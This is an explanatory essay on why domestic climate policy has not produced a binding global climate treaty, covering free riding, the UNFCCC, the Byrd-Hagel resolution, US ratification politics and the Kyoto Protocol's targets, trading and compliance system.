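# Domestic climate policy and the failure to produce a binding climate treaty

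## What a binding global limit on emissions would require

Greenhouse gases, chiefly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas, trap heat and warm the planet. To limit emissions, many governments have passed domestic climate laws, and the European Union runs a market in emission permits under a fixed cap. Governments have also concluded three main climate treaties: the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. All three are law between the states that joined them, but none sets a binding and enforceable limit on the world's emissions.

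### Free riding

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from Ohio or Guangdong. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost of the cut but shares the benefit with every other country. A country free rides when it benefits from others' cuts without making its own.

An invented example shows how strong the temptation is. Ten identical countries can each cut one tonne of emissions for $50, and each tonne cut prevents $10 of damage in every country. A country that cuts alone pays $50 and gets back $10, so it loses $40. If all ten cut, each pays $50 and gets back $100, so it gains $50.

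| Countries that cut | Net result for each that cuts | Net result for each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | –$40 | +$10 |
| 5 | $0 | +$50 |
| 6 | +$10 | +$60 |
| 9 | +$40 | +$90 |
| 10 | +$50 | – |

If nine countries have joined, the tenth gets $90 by staying out and $50 by joining, so it stays out. Every other country faces the same choice, because cutting emissions always costs a government $50 and brings it only $10 in benefits, whatever the others do. Ten governments that each follow their own interest will therefore cut nothing, although all ten would be better off if they all cut, as the bottom row of the table shows.

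Unlike a promise to cut emissions, a penalty of more than $40 for not cutting them would change this calculation, provided the country could not avoid the penalty by leaving the treaty. Trade restrictions are the penalty most often proposed, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used them.

Real countries differ from these ten. A large economy collects a larger share of the global benefit from its own cuts. Some cuts also bring enough local benefits, such as cleaner air or lower fuel bills, to justify their cost. The preamble to the 1992 convention acknowledges that some climate measures "can be justified economically in their own right" (United Nations, 1992). If a cut in the example brought $45 of purely local gains, each country would make it without a treaty. The theory therefore predicts that governments will make the cuts that are worthwhile at home but stop well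 short of what would benefit everyone. This is roughly compatible with a world of many climate laws and no enforceable global limit. *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that most scientists and governments accept that halting further warming would take a concerted effort by all the major emitters.

### Four meanings of "binding"

Arguments about climate treaties often go wrong because people use the word "binding" for several distinct issues. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016) separates seven of them, but four properties are enough to follow the history of the climate talks.

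A treaty is binding as a whole if it is a written agreement between states under international law, which its parties must carry out in good faith. Such a treaty can still mix duties with recommendations and statements of hope. The verb usually shows the difference, since "shall" creates an obligation and "should" a recommendation. A binding treaty therefore may not contain a binding numerical target, which exists only where a country has a legal duty to keep its emissions to a stated figure. Coverage is the extent to which the large emitters are inside the treaty and under its limits. Enforcement means that a country that breaks its commitment suffers a consequence it cannot easily avoid, for instance by leaving the treaty.

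Even specialists confuse these concepts. Bodansky cites Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, who wrote that treaties must contain enforceable rules with sanctions and concluded that the Paris Agreement was "essentially a statement of good intentions". He replies that many, perhaps most, international agreements are law even though they provide little enforcement. Countries can also face sanctions without breaking any rule. For example, the Pelly Amendment, a US statute, provides for trade sanctions against countries that undermine an international conservation programme.

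| Property | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Binding as a treaty | Yes | Yes |
| Binding numerical targets | Yes, for developed countries only | No; each country writes its own pledge and has no legal duty to achieve it |
| Coverage of all large emitters | No; its targets applied to about a quarter of world emissions when it took effect | Broad, but without the United States since January 2026 |
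| Enforcement | Weak; it had a compliance committee, but a country could leave | None |

A country can easily leave the 1992 convention or the Paris Agreement. After three years as a party to either, it can withdraw by giving one year's written notice. The United States gave notice under Paris on 27 January 2025 and left exactly a year later, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025). The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program ranks the country as the world's second-largest emitter and the largest in history.

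Strengthening one of the four properties does not always make a treaty more effective, because it can weaken another. According to an essay from the Carnegie Council that draws on the work of the economist Scott Barrett, a regime's effect depends on how ambitious its provisions are, how many states take part and how far they comply. In the Paris talks, the European Union argued that a legal duty to implement pledges would make governments more likely to act. The United States answered that such a duty would drive some countries away and lead others to pledge less. Both effects are plausible, and Bodansky finds that empirical studies have not settled which is larger. In the ten-country example, six countries that each cut a full tonne achieve more than ten that each cut half a tonne, but a strict treaty with only four members achieves less than either.

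### The 1992 framework convention

Both later treaties were adopted under the UNFCCC, which governments signed at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro and which entered into force in 1994. Its objective is to stop the build-up of greenhouse gases before it causes "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference" with the climate. Article 2 does not specify the concentration at which the build-up must stop and sets only conditions: ecosystems should have time to adapt naturally, food production should not be threatened, and economic development should be able to continue.

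Such vagueness is normal in a framework convention, which attracts wide membership by leaving the specifics for later. Every party must still compile an inventory of its emissions, run a national programme of measures against climate change, and report on both. The convention thus made national climate policy an international obligation from the start, but let each government decide how strong that policy would be.

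The convention places heavier duties on the countries in Annex I, a list of the industrialised states and the former communist states then moving to market economies. One clause of Article 4.2 obliges each Annex I country to adopt policies that limit its emissions, but only recognises that a return to earlier levels by the end of the 1990s would help. The next clause obliges each country to report on those policies, "with the aim of returning" to 1990 levels. Neither clause obliges a country to reach a specific level by a specific date. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* attributes this to American insistence, and Bodansky calls the legal status of the targets perhaps the hardest issue of the whole negotiation. The Council on Foreign Relations timeline *UN Climate Talks* says the convention has no targets or timetables, though it is more exact to say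 that it has a non-binding aim.

The convention has two classes of country because of the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All countries share the duty to protect the climate, but developed countries should take the lead. The preamble justifies this on the grounds that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, while emissions per person in developing countries were still low. Annex II is a shorter list of countries that must also help to pay. Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on that money and on the transfer of technology, and poverty eradication remains among their "first and overriding priorities".

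The fairness of this rule is hard to fault on the facts of 1992, but the same preamble predicts that developing countries' share of world emissions will grow. Article 4.2 allows the annexes to be amended only with the approval of the country concerned, and lets any other country volunteer for the Annex I duties. A fast-growing emitter outside Annex I could therefore stay outside for as long as it liked. In the ten-country example, the convention excused some of the ten from the heavier duties at the outset and had no means of requiring them to take on those duties later.

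### Decisions by consensus

The members of the convention meet every year as the Conference of the Parties, or COP. Most environmental treaties let such a meeting vote as a last resort, but the climate COPs take their substantive decisions by consensus. In *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, Joanna Depledge (2024) shows that nobody designed the process to work this way.

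The first COP, in Berlin in 1995, was supposed to adopt rules of procedure, which the convention required it to do by consensus. The secretariat's draft included a rule 42 that allowed a two-thirds vote once all efforts at agreement had failed. Oil exporters, principally Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, objected. They took advice from US-based lobbyists with ties to fossil fuel and car companies, some of whom passed notes to delegates during the sessions. A new protocol with emission limits was already under discussion, and consensus would let the exporters block it. The United States and some European countries also wanted consensus, but for decisions about money. The conference applied the whole draft except rule 42, according to a UNFCCC document of the time. More than thirty years later, the rules have still not been adopted. When countries cannot agree on an item, it moves to the next session's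 agenda, as happened in 2026 to a text on adaptation, according to Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?*.

No text defines consensus in the UN climate talks. In practice it means that nobody states an objection, but the chair has some freedom to decide whether an objection counts. Six countries prevented the formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord in 2009. A year later, in Cancún, the Mexican president of the conference overruled Bolivia's objection and declared that consensus did not mean unanimity.

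Majority voting could have produced stronger texts, but it could not have made a reluctant country join a treaty. Depledge concedes that the consensus rule did not stop the adoption of Kyoto or Paris, though she also counts many decisions that a handful of objectors weakened or delayed. The convention already permits amendments by a three-quarters majority, but an amendment binds only the governments that ratify it, that is, formally consent to it. A country could therefore still have stayed out and benefited from other countries' emission cuts.

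### How the United States joins an agreement

Ratification is a domestic matter, and the American procedure has shaped the climate treaties more than any other country's. In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states. In American law, the word means an agreement that the president ratifies after two thirds of the senators voting have approved it. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it. Mulligan describes the other routes in *International Law and Agreements* (2023). Both houses of Congress can approve an agreement through ordinary legislation. The president can also conclude a binding executive agreement without the Senate's consent, in some cases on presidential authority alone, or sign a document that creates no legal obligations.

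The Senate approved the UNFCCC in 1992 by voice vote, with no opposition. No president ever submitted the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement by executive agreement, which was possible partly because American negotiators had worked to keep the text free of new duties that might need the Senate's approval. The way a government plans to join a treaty therefore affects the treaty's contents long before anyone ratifies it. A binding emission target would probably need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a government that doubts it can win that vote has reason to bargain for something weaker.

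The recent record gives little support for the idea that Senate approval makes a commitment last. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement, which the Senate had never approved, and then from the UNFCCC, which the Senate had approved in 1992. The UNFCCC withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026). Whether a president may leave a Senate-approved treaty alone is formally unsettled, because the Supreme Court declined to decide the point in 1979. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, expect the courts to stay out. They also argue that the 1992 vote still authorises a future president to rejoin, but others disagree, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. The Washington Times (2026) reported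 on a Republican bill that would require a two-thirds vote for any climate agreement, including Paris.

### What national rules might do

Meanwhile, national governments have continued to make climate law, and it is unclear how this affects the chances of a global regime.

Domestic climate policy might help a binding treaty to form. A country that regulates early can make clean technology cheaper for everyone, and its companies, once they bear the cost, may want foreign rivals to bear it too. In the ten-country example, if the cost of a cut falls from $50 to $20, only three countries need to act together to come out ahead, rather than six. Below $10, each country would cut emissions out of self-interest, so a treaty would add little.

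National rules might also take a treaty's place. A government with its own climate law can reject outside limits by arguing that it is already acting. It can also no longer offer the cuts already written into that law in exchange for another country's cuts.

Domestic climate policies might do little to help or hinder a binding treaty, because costs, the number of large emitters and procedures such as the Senate's decide the outcome. It is hard to tell whether the policies matter, since a national law passed before a treaty need not have caused it. The evidence is mostly the order of events and the reasons that governments and legislators gave at the time.

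## The Byrd-Hagel resolution and the US refusal to ratify Kyoto, 1997–2001

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before governments concluded the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 to tell President Bill Clinton what kind of climate treaty it would not accept. Senate Resolution 98 is usually called the Byrd-Hagel resolution, after Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The United States later signed the protocol but never ratified it, and the resolution is often blamed. The evidence suggests that the protocol lacked the votes for ratification anyway, and that the resolution had more influence on later climate agreements.

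### The text

The Senate was reacting to the Berlin Mandate, which the UNFCCC's members adopted at their first conference in 1995. The mandate opened talks on stronger commitments by Annex I countries for the period after 2000 and ruled out new commitments for developing countries. In July 1996 the Clinton administration called for the Annex I limits to be legally binding. By 1997, therefore, the talks were heading toward a treaty that would set a binding emissions limit for the United States but not for China, India, Brazil, Mexico or South Korea.

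The final text and the floor debate are in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). The resolution says that the United States should not sign any agreement under the UNFCCC, at Kyoto "or thereafter", that fails either of two conditions:

- If the agreement mandates new commitments for the Annex I countries, it must also require developing countries to take on "new specific scheduled commitments" to curb their own emissions, and to do so in the same period.
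- It must not cause "serious harm to the economy of the United States".

The resolution does not define "serious harm" or specify who should judge it. Under the resolution, any agreement that needs the Senate's consent should also come with an explanation of the laws and regulations required to carry it out and an analysis of its cost to the economy.

The Byrd-Hagel resolution had no legal force. It was a "sense of the Senate" resolution, which states the opinion of one chamber, and Clinton remained free to sign any agreement. It mattered because ratification would need a two-thirds vote, and 65 senators had sponsored the resolution before it reached the floor. Byrd said that the Constitution gives the Senate the right to advise on treaties as well as consent to them, and that senators had too often settled for voting yes or no after negotiations ended.

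### Opposite reasons for the same vote

The debate lasted about two hours. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat who wanted a treaty, called the sponsors a "strange hybrid" because some accepted the science and some wanted no treaty at all. Byrd, one of the two lead sponsors, believed human activity was probably changing the climate and wanted binding commitments from every large emitter. Hagel, the other, said the need for a treaty was questionable and that scientists had not established that there was a problem.

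James Inhofe of Oklahoma voted for the resolution and said he would oppose ratification under any circumstances. Jon Kyl of Arizona voted for it but thought it too weak, because it implied that the United States would accept binding limits if developing countries did. John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, and Max Baucus, a Montana Democrat, also voted for it, although they wanted binding limits. Patty Murray of Washington supported a negotiated treaty and hoped the vote would strengthen the American bargaining position.

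Senators also disagreed about what they were asking of developing countries. The majority leader, Trent Lott, thought the resolution required them to comply with "the same regulations at the same time". Byrd rejected that reading twice, in prepared exchanges with Chafee and with Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico. He said each country should make binding commitments suited to its level of industrialisation, starting in the same period as the rich countries', and that the initial ones could be modest. Kerry went further and would have given a country without the money or technology several extra years to reach a goal. Kyl pointed out that a developing country could accept the common timetable and a limit so loose that it changed nothing. The resolution could attract 95 votes partly because it did not settle this disagreement.

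Senators who wanted developing countries included were worried about free riding and carbon leakage, the movement of emitting production to places with weaker climate rules. Hagel quoted a draft study for the Department of Energy on six industries, including steel, chemicals and cement. It concluded that limits on rich countries alone would mostly shift output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the treaty. Speakers also cited projections that China would overtake the United States as the largest emitter by 2015. China did so in about 2006, so the senators had, if anything, understated the problem with exempting developing countries.

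On the other side, Murray said that developed countries had historically emitted more per person and could more easily bear the cost, in line with the UNFCCC's principle that they should take the lead. Byrd's proposal of modest initial limits that tightened over time would have partly met both concerns, but it required developing countries to accept some binding limit.

### Unions, manufacturers and farmers

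Hagel remarked that the issue had united business, labour and agriculture, and the debate supports his claim. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, said that an agreement could not work unless developing countries made the same commitments as the United States, and estimated that the treaty would cost 1.25 to 1.5 million American jobs. The National Association of Manufacturers told Hagel's subcommittee that investment would move to developing countries with little or no benefit to the environment. The American Farm Bureau called the treaty a back-door energy tax. In November 1996 it had joined 17 other farm and food organisations in a letter asking Clinton to withdraw his support for binding caps until scientists agreed more firmly that they were justified.

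The unions' position probably mattered most for Democrats. Barbara Mikulski of Maryland, who supported international action on the environment, said jobs were her only reason for voting for the resolution.

Senators had no agreed figure for the cost. Estimates of American job losses cited in the debate ranged from 250,000 to nearly 2 million, and Wendell Ford of Kentucky cited up to 600,000 a year. The administration had promised its own economic analysis for more than a year, but according to Hagel, Janet Yellen, chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, had told a House committee earlier that month that the effort had failed. The opponents' figures therefore went largely unanswered.

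The best-known lobby group was the Global Climate Coalition, which oil, coal, electricity and car companies and their trade associations formed in 1989 to oppose mandatory emission cuts. In June 1997 it testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about the "European bubble", a plan under which European Union members would share one target and trade reductions among themselves. It complained that American companies would have no similar arrangement. Chafee, who unlike the coalition wanted a treaty, repeated the point on the Senate floor. In the autumn, industry groups spent about $13 million on advertisements against the treaty with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work", an argument close to the resolution's own.

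It is hard to say how much of the Senate's opposition came from lobbying. According to State Department talking points for a June 2001 meeting with the coalition, President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto partly because of its advice. That is some evidence of influence, but officials have a motive to flatter the people they meet. Senators from coal, steel and farming states also had voters whose jobs depended on cheap energy, and would have heard from them even without the coalition.

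### Kyoto and the American signature

Governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. The United States accepted a target of 7% below its 1990 emissions, averaged over 2008 to 2012, but developing countries accepted no targets. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1998), Byrd said that China had answered the request for binding commitments with "an unambiguous 'no'", so the protocol failed the condition on developing countries. Nobody could yet tell whether it met the condition on economic harm, because the administration had not supplied an analysis. He saw "virtually no chance" of the protocol winning a two-thirds vote.

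Byrd nevertheless praised the negotiators and called the protocol a work in progress. He was particularly pleased that they had won emissions trading, which lets a country meet part of its target by paying for cheaper cuts elsewhere. The idea came from the US Clean Air Act of 1990, which had set up a market in permits for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Baucus said in the 1997 debate that this market had cut pollution for less than a tenth of the cost that industry predicted. The domestic policy helped to shape the treaty but did not produce the votes to ratify it, and Hagel had told the Senate that he opposed emissions trading in any form.

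The United States had no national law limiting carbon dioxide. Clinton's 1993 climate plan relied on voluntary programmes, and by the late 1990s American emissions were at least 11% above their 1990 level. Ratifying Kyoto would have committed the country to a deep cut before Congress had agreed on how to make it.

Byrd asked Clinton not to sign the protocol yet, because he feared that developing countries would take a signature as proof that the American demand for their participation was not serious. The United States signed on 12 November 1998, during the next climate conference in Buenos Aires, a day after Argentina had promised to take on a target of its own. The signature went against the wording of the resolution, which said that the country should not be "a signatory", but only ratification would have committed the country to the emission target.

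Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate. Susan Biniaz, the State Department's lead climate lawyer from 1989 to early 2017, attributes this in *The Paris Agreement* (2019) to the lack of "meaningful participation" by "key" developing countries. That condition was the administration's softer version of the resolution's demand.

### Two estimates of the cost

In 1998 two federal bodies published estimates of Kyoto's cost that appeared to contradict each other. The Council of Economic Advisers issued the administration's analysis in July. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), an independent statistical agency inside the Department of Energy, published *Impacts of the Kyoto Protocol on U.S. Energy Markets and Economic Activity* (1998) in October. The EIA prepared its report for the Republican-controlled House Committee on Science, using assumptions the committee specified.

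| | Council of Economic Advisers | EIA |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost around 2010 | $7–12 billion | $13–397 billion (1992 dollars) |
| Share of GDP | About 0.1% | 0.1–4.2% |
| Price per tonne of carbon | $14–23 | $67–348 |
| Purchases of cuts abroad | Extensive, with key developing countries taking part | From extensive to none, depending on the case |

Most of the difference comes from how much of the cut the United States would make at home. The EIA model adds a carbon price to fuel prices and raises it until emissions fall to a given level, so a tighter domestic limit means a higher carbon price. Byrd calculated that the Kyoto target would put American emissions in 2008–2012 more than 30% below where they would otherwise be. If emissions in 1990 were 100, they would be 93 instead of about 133, a cut of 40 points.

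In the EIA's mildest case, domestic energy emissions reach 124 (1990 = 100), only about 9 points below their projected level without Kyoto. Foreign permits and forestry would have to cover the other 31 points needed to meet the target. In its harshest case, the United States makes the entire cut in its own energy use and loses 4.2% of GDP.

The council assumed that trading would work well and that large developing countries would join it, which would give American companies access to many cheap reductions. Kyoto permitted trading between Annex I countries but left the trading rules for later. It also let rich countries earn credits from individual projects in developing countries, but this was much less participation than the council had assumed.

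The council's figure covers the direct cost of cutting emissions and buying permits. The EIA also modelled the disruption from a rapid rise in energy prices, with serious action starting only in 2005. It expected GDP in 2020 to be just 0.2% to 0.8% lower than without the measures, according to its announcement of the study, so much of the worst-case loss in 2010 was a cost of transition.

Advocates on both sides focused on the top of the EIA's range. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Department of Energy's Report On the Impact of Kyoto* highlighted a possible 66-cent rise in the price of a gallon of petrol and said the study clearly contradicted the White House. The Alliance to Save Energy's *EIA Report Steering Policy Makers Wrong* (1998) objected that the EIA had failed to consider energy efficiency, which would lower the cost of the same emissions cut.

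At the low end of the range, however, both agencies put the cost at about 0.1% of GDP. They disagreed mainly about whether the United States could count on buying most of its reductions abroad. This links the resolution's two conditions, because Kyoto would be cheap if developing countries took part and could be expensive if they did not. The administration's low estimate depended on participation that Kyoto had not secured.

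### Bush's rejection

George W. Bush took office in January 2001. On 13 March he wrote to Hagel and three other Republican senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol because it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. These objections matched the resolution's two conditions. Bush also cited the Senate's 95–0 vote as proof of a clear consensus that the protocol was unfair and ineffective.

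Byrd objected to this use of his resolution. In a speech on 4 May (Congressional Record, 2001), he pointed out that the Senate had never voted on Kyoto. He agreed that the protocol in its current form did not meet the resolution's terms, but said the resolution had been guidance to negotiators and "a dose of reality" about what any administration would need to win the Senate's consent, not a reason to leave the talks. He said that by abandoning them, Bush could lose American gains such as emissions trading.

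Byrd then called for a treaty with binding limits for industrialised countries and the largest developing emitters, achievable initial targets that tightened over time, and tough enforcement provisions. He said China's first commitment could be modest so that its economy could keep growing. He also said that voluntary programmes had already failed and that new technology would not be enough without binding commitments.

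Hagel spoke six days later (Congressional Record, 2001). He said Bush had "merely stated the obvious". He argued that the protocol could never have been ratified, that the Clinton administration had known this, and that no major industrialised country had ratified it either. Hagel wanted to return to the 1992 convention as it stood before the Berlin Mandate and to build on domestic energy policy and research. Although both men had sponsored the 1997 resolution, Hagel, unlike Byrd, did not call for binding limits.

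### Whether the resolution stopped ratification

Hagel was probably right that the Senate would have rejected Kyoto in any case. Republicans held 55 of the 100 seats when Kyoto was agreed, so with every senator voting, ratification would have needed 22 Republicans even if all 45 Democrats supported it. Those Democrats included Byrd, who had promised to help kill any treaty that left developing countries "off the hook". The unions' opposition and the lack of a credible cost estimate would have been just as damaging without a resolution. The 95–0 vote is not good evidence for Hagel's claim, since Kerry, Chafee and others who voted yes might have supported a treaty that fell somewhat short of the resolution.

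The resolution might have helped ratification if it had persuaded other governments to change the treaty, as Byrd and several of the senators who wanted a treaty hoped. But governments had promised developing countries an exemption in the Berlin Mandate two years earlier, and developing countries insisted on it. American negotiators therefore had to choose between accepting a protocol that the Senate would reject and returning without one.

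Jon Hovi, Detlef Sprinz and Guri Bang examined why negotiators produced an agreement that the United States could not ratify, in *Why the United States Did Not Become a Party to the Kyoto Protocol* (2012). They interviewed 26 participants and observers from Germany, Norway and the United States about three possible explanations:

- Delegations at Kyoto thought that the Senate was bluffing.
- The Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weaker one with it.
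- The Clinton administration had given up on the Senate and wanted an agreement that would make it look climate-friendly.

Each explanation had some support among the interviewees, but they most favored the view that the administration had given up on ratification. They were recalling events from more than a decade earlier, and people who worked on a failed policy may be inclined to blame the politicians in charge. Still, the finding is consistent with Clinton signing the protocol but never submitting it to the Senate. If it is correct, the resolution convinced the administration that ratification was hopeless and so removed a reason to negotiate a text the Senate could approve, an effect its sponsors did not intend.

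### The terms for later presidents

The resolution's influence on later agreements is easier to trace. According to Biniaz, Bush's administration eventually returned to the climate talks and sought an agreement that would include China and other large developing countries and let each country choose its own actions, without a legal duty to achieve them. It ran out of time and probably lacked the credibility to win over other governments. Barack Obama's administration refused from the start to accept binding emission commitments for developed countries unless at least the major developing emitters accepted them too. It also wanted each country to set its own target. This addressed the fear of economic harm, because a government could choose a target it thought affordable and change it later.

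The resolution was not the only cause of this policy. Without it, a president would still have needed 67 Senate votes for a treaty with binding targets, and China's exemption became harder to defend every year as its emissions grew. But two administrations from different parties used the resolution's test, which suggests that it influenced policy as well as reflecting opinion in 1997.

Biniaz argues that the Paris Agreement satisfies the Byrd-Hagel resolution. Strictly speaking, she says, the resolution's condition on developing countries does not apply, because the Paris targets are not legally binding. She thinks the agreement also meets that condition in spirit, since its terms cover developed and developing countries alike. Hagel told a House hearing in 2019 that he had supported Paris because it met the resolution's requirements.

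It is therefore odd that the resolution hardly figured in the American argument over leaving Paris. Biniaz (2018), in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, notes that neither the Trump administration nor the Senate appeared to use it in judging the agreement. Trump said that Paris would impose "draconian" economic burdens, which sounds like the resolution's condition on economic harm. The 22 senators who wrote to him in favour of withdrawal focused on the risk of lawsuits. The most likely explanation is that Paris satisfied the resolution, so opponents had little use for it. Biniaz helped to negotiate Paris and is defending her own work, but Hagel's testimony independently supports her reading.

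Byrd, who died in 2010, might have been harder to satisfy. His resolution opposed a treaty that bound rich countries but exempted poor ones, and negotiators could meet that objection by setting binding targets for every large emitter or for no country at all. In 2001 Byrd asked for binding targets for every large emitter. Developing countries had refused such targets at Kyoto, and the Paris Agreement made no country's target binding.

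## The Kyoto Protocol among the countries that ratified it

The Kyoto Protocol is the only global climate treaty to have given countries binding numerical emission targets, so it is the best available test of what a legal duty to cut emissions achieves. The United States did not take part, but all 36 developed and former communist countries that participated throughout the first period, from 2008 to 2012, complied. As a group, however, they could have complied with almost no effort, and Canada, which faced a large shortfall, left the treaty before it could be held to account.

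### The targets

Annex B of the protocol lists the countries with targets, and the list is nearly the same as Annex I of the 1992 convention. Each target limits a country's average annual emissions over the five-year commitment period to a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990.

| Country | Target for 2008–2012, compared with base year |
|---|---|
| European Union (15 members) | –8% |
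| United States (never ratified) | –7% |
| Japan | –6% |
| Canada (withdrew in 2012) | –6% |
| Russia, Ukraine, New Zealand | 0% |
| Norway | +1% |
| Australia | +8% |
| Iceland | +10% |

The EU members' shared target is the "European bubble" that American industry had complained about. Morel and Shishlov (2014) calculate in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* that the original targets added up to a 5% cut. Without the United States and Canada, the remaining 36 countries had to cut by only 4%.

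The protocol converted each country's percentage target into a stock of allowances, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. A country with base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes and a target of –6% received 94 million allowances a year, or 470 million for the five-year period. At the end of the period, it had to hold an allowance or an approved credit for every tonne it had emitted. A country could therefore emit more than its target and still meet its legal obligation by buying allowances or credits to cover the difference.

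Some countries also obtained special rules. Australia could count emissions from land clearing in its base year, which gave it extra allowances equal to 31.6% of its base-year emissions. Iceland could exclude four industrial plants, which produced 14% of its emissions, from its total. Morel and Shishlov think these concessions were worth making because they brought countries into the protocol and did little harm to the overall result.

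### How Russia brought the treaty into force

Article 25 set two conditions for the protocol to take effect. At least 55 members of the 1992 convention had to ratify it, and they had to include Annex I countries that together produced at least 55% of all Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

Governments met the first condition in 2002, but the second was harder to meet. The United States accounted for 36.1% of the 1990 emissions and Russia for 17.4%. After President Bush rejected the treaty, the protocol's entry into force depended on Russia, because the other Annex I countries together accounted for only 46.5%. Russia ratified in November 2004, which raised the total from about 44% to about 62%, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

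Russia had little to lose by ratifying, because its target allowed it to emit as much as in 1990 and its emissions had fallen far below that level. According to Morel and Shishlov, Russia was potentially the treaty's biggest beneficiary, and it arguably ratified in exchange for European support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The 55% rule was meant to keep the treaty from taking effect without the large emitters, but it gave the most bargaining power to Russia, which would not have to cut its emissions.

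### Trading and the surplus from the Soviet collapse

A country that was short of allowances had three ways to obtain more:

- **Emissions trading.** It could buy unused allowances from another country with a target.
- **Joint implementation.** It could pay for a project that cut emissions in another country with a target. The host country converted some of its own allowances into credits for the buyer, so the total number of permits stayed the same.
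- **The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM).** It could pay for a project in a developing country. That country had no target and no allowances to give up, so the credits added to the total.

A CDM credit offset the buyer's emissions only if the project behind it would not have happened without the payment. Otherwise the buyer emitted an extra tonne with no matching cut elsewhere. By January 2014 the CDM had issued 1.4 billion credits, equal to 2.4% of the participating countries' base-year emissions over the period. More than 90% came from China, India, South Korea, Brazil and Mexico, and about 55% came from projects that destroyed two industrial gases. The CDM gave the large developing countries a reason to support Kyoto, but they took part as sellers of credits and had no emission limits of their own.

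A much larger supply of permits came from the former communist countries. Their targets were based on emissions around 1990, before the collapse of Soviet-era industry. Morel and Shishlov estimate that by 1997, when governments agreed the targets, these countries' emissions had already fallen by 2.22 billion tonnes a year. Critics called the resulting surplus "hot air", because a country that bought it could emit more even though the seller had done nothing new to reduce its own emissions.

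The negotiators at Kyoto knew about the surplus and expected the United States to buy much of it. The American withdrawal left the sellers without their largest expected customer. The IPCC (2007), the UN's scientific panel on climate change, reviewed studies of the consequences. It reported that spare Russian and Ukrainian allowances roughly matched the shortfall in Europe, Japan, Canada and elsewhere, so the group would probably meet its joint target "with virtually no effort".

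Some buyers of surplus allowances had the sellers agree to spend the money on cutting emissions. Japan bought allowances from Ukraine, Estonia and the Czech Republic on these terms. Estonia sold 72.6 million allowances to various buyers for €388 million, or a little over €5 each.

Ukraine and France both had binding targets, but only France had so few spare allowances that it had a reason to be careful in awarding joint implementation credits. Nitric acid factories in both countries earned these credits for reducing nitrous oxide. The number of credits depended on the baseline, an estimate of what a factory would have emitted without the project. Ukraine, with a surplus of 2.6 billion tonnes, used the most generous baseline it could. France used much stricter baselines, so that part of each cut counted towards its own target.

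### The compliance system

UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism* calls the system among the most "comprehensive and rigorous" of any environmental treaty. As a legal procedure, it deserves the description. A Compliance Committee had two branches, one to advise countries in difficulty and one to enforce the rules. The enforcement branch had ten members with legal experience, who sat as individuals and not as their governments' delegates. A case about a missed target would have gone through these steps:

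1. Independent experts review the country's final emissions inventory. The country then has 100 days to buy any permits it lacks.
2. If it is still short, the experts can refer the matter to the committee. Another country can also do so if it supplies evidence.
3. The country can make written submissions and ask for a hearing, normally in public. The branch issues a preliminary finding and then a final one, about 35 weeks after it receives the case.
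4. If the members cannot agree, a finding against the country needs three quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from Annex I countries and a majority of the others.
5. The branch publicly declares the country in breach. For every tonne of excess, it deducts 1.3 tonnes from the country's allowances for the next period. The country must also submit a plan for returning to compliance and may not sell allowances until the branch reinstates it.
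6. The country can appeal to the full meeting of the parties, but only on the ground that it did not get a fair hearing. Climate Action Network (2021) notes that the decision stands in the meantime and that overturning it takes a three-quarters vote.

The additional 0.3 tonnes works like interest on a loan. A country that emits 100 tonnes too many has 130 tonnes deducted from its future allowances.

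The deduction was weak because it depended on a future target that the country itself would help negotiate. A government that expected to lose allowances could ask for a looser target to offset the loss, or refuse to accept a target. A country that missed its reduced target too would face another deduction.

The ban on selling was also poorly suited to the offence, because a country that has exceeded its target has no permits to sell and so loses little. The ban could hurt a country with a surplus, such as Ukraine, and there the system did work. Ukraine lost the right to transfer credits in late 2011, after reviewers found that its emissions inventory was incomplete, and regained it in 2012.

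The legal status of the penalties was also a problem. Article 18 of the protocol requires an amendment for any compliance procedure with "binding consequences". At their first meeting, in Montreal in 2005, the parties instead adopted the compliance system by an ordinary decision. The draft of that decision, UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), records that Saudi Arabia had proposed an amendment and defers the question of whether to adopt one. According to the UNFCCC, the parties discussed the question for seven years and closed the discussion at Doha in 2012 without adopting anything.

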